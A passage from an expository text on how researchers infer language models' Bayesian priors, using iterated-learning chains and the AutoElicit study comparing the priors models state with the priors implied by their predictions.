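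The barometer example shows why this works. We start with "rain" and draw a barometer reading from the probabilities for rain, 0.75 for a fall and 0.25 for no fall. The agent then draws "rain" or "dry" from its posterior given that reading, and we draw the next reading from the probabilities for its answer. The table shows the probability that the agent says "rain" after each round, starting from either "rain" or "dry".

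| Starting point | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Dry | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both chains approach 0.40, the agent's prior. Nobody ever has to ask the agent for it.

The method requires the agent to draw its answers at random from its posterior. If it always gives the more probable answer instead, saying "rain" after every fall and "dry" otherwise, the chain settles at 0.50 whatever the starting point, and the researcher infers the wrong prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines how to tell whether a model's answers are random draws or fixed choices in experiments of this kind. This matters especially for post-trained models, which often put nearly all their probability on one reply.

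Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task at temperature 1. The priors they inferred for GPT-4 resembled those that psychologists had found in people with the same method. In each round of the coin-flip task, GPT-4 saw ten results and estimated the share of heads in the next 100, and the next round's ten flips came from a coin with that share. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. This would suggest a strong prior that coins are heavily biased, far from the textbook odds that models state when asked about a coin.

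A model with no prior about coins could produce the same pattern by just reporting the share of heads it had seen. Chance would move that share up and down until one round came out all heads or all tails, and every later round would then be the same.

Zhu and Griffiths tested more directly whether an inferred prior helps explain GPT-4's judgments. They told GPT-4 how often a gene was active in DNA fragments with and without a certain protein, and asked how much the protein affected the gene. They inferred a prior from chains with 16 fragments in each group and used it to predict GPT-4's judgments for groups of 8, 16 or 32. For proteins that activate the gene, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that suppress the gene, the correlation was 0.79 for the inferred prior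 and 0.72 for the uniform prior, but the inferred prior had a slightly larger typical error, 0.27 against 0.26.

The inferred prior thus helped a little. It was compared with generic priors, not with a prior that GPT-4 stated, so the comparison doesn't show whether the inferred prior or the stated one guides GPT-4's judgments.

### Stated priors that the model does not use

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, compared the two kinds of prior directly, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They wanted simple statistical models that predict illness from a few measurements, and with a good prior such models need data from fewer patients. Each statistical model multiplies every measurement by a weight and adds the results, so the prior is a set of credences about the weights.

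To get a stated prior, the researchers asked the language model for its best guess of each weight and how uncertain the guess was. They repeated this with 100 wordings of the task and combined the answers. To infer a prior, they asked the language model to predict outcomes for made-up cases, without showing it any real ones, and calculated which weights would produce those predictions. They did this many times to get a range of weights. They then added real cases to the prompt and repeated the procedure to get the posterior the model seemed to be using.

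The prior over the weights inferred from the models' predictions was less informative than the prior the models stated. Capstick and colleagues then applied Bayes' theorem to the inferred prior and the real cases, and compared the result with the posterior inferred from the models' predictions. On real medical data, the two posteriors did not consistently match.

The stated priors were still useful. A statistical model that combined them with data by Bayes' theorem predicted better than the language model itself on every task. In a study of people with dementia, this model reached the same accuracy at detecting urinary infections as a statistical model with an uninformative prior, but more than six months sooner.

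Some of the difference between the stated and inferred priors may come from poor arithmetic. A language model might hold definite credences about the weights but multiply and add badly when it makes a prediction. The inferred weights would then vary widely, making the model's prior look vaguer than it is. A defender of stated probabilities could say that the stated prior is the model's credence and that the model applies it badly. This defense is less convincing for a model that has to act on its predictions, since it would act as if it had the vaguer prior.

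If a prior is whatever explains a model's choices, the numbers that the models stated in Capstick and colleagues' tests are not their priors. The inferred numbers are better candidates, but the models didn't reliably update them by Bayes' theorem, so a prior that explains a model's predictions before it sees the data may not explain its predictions afterwards.
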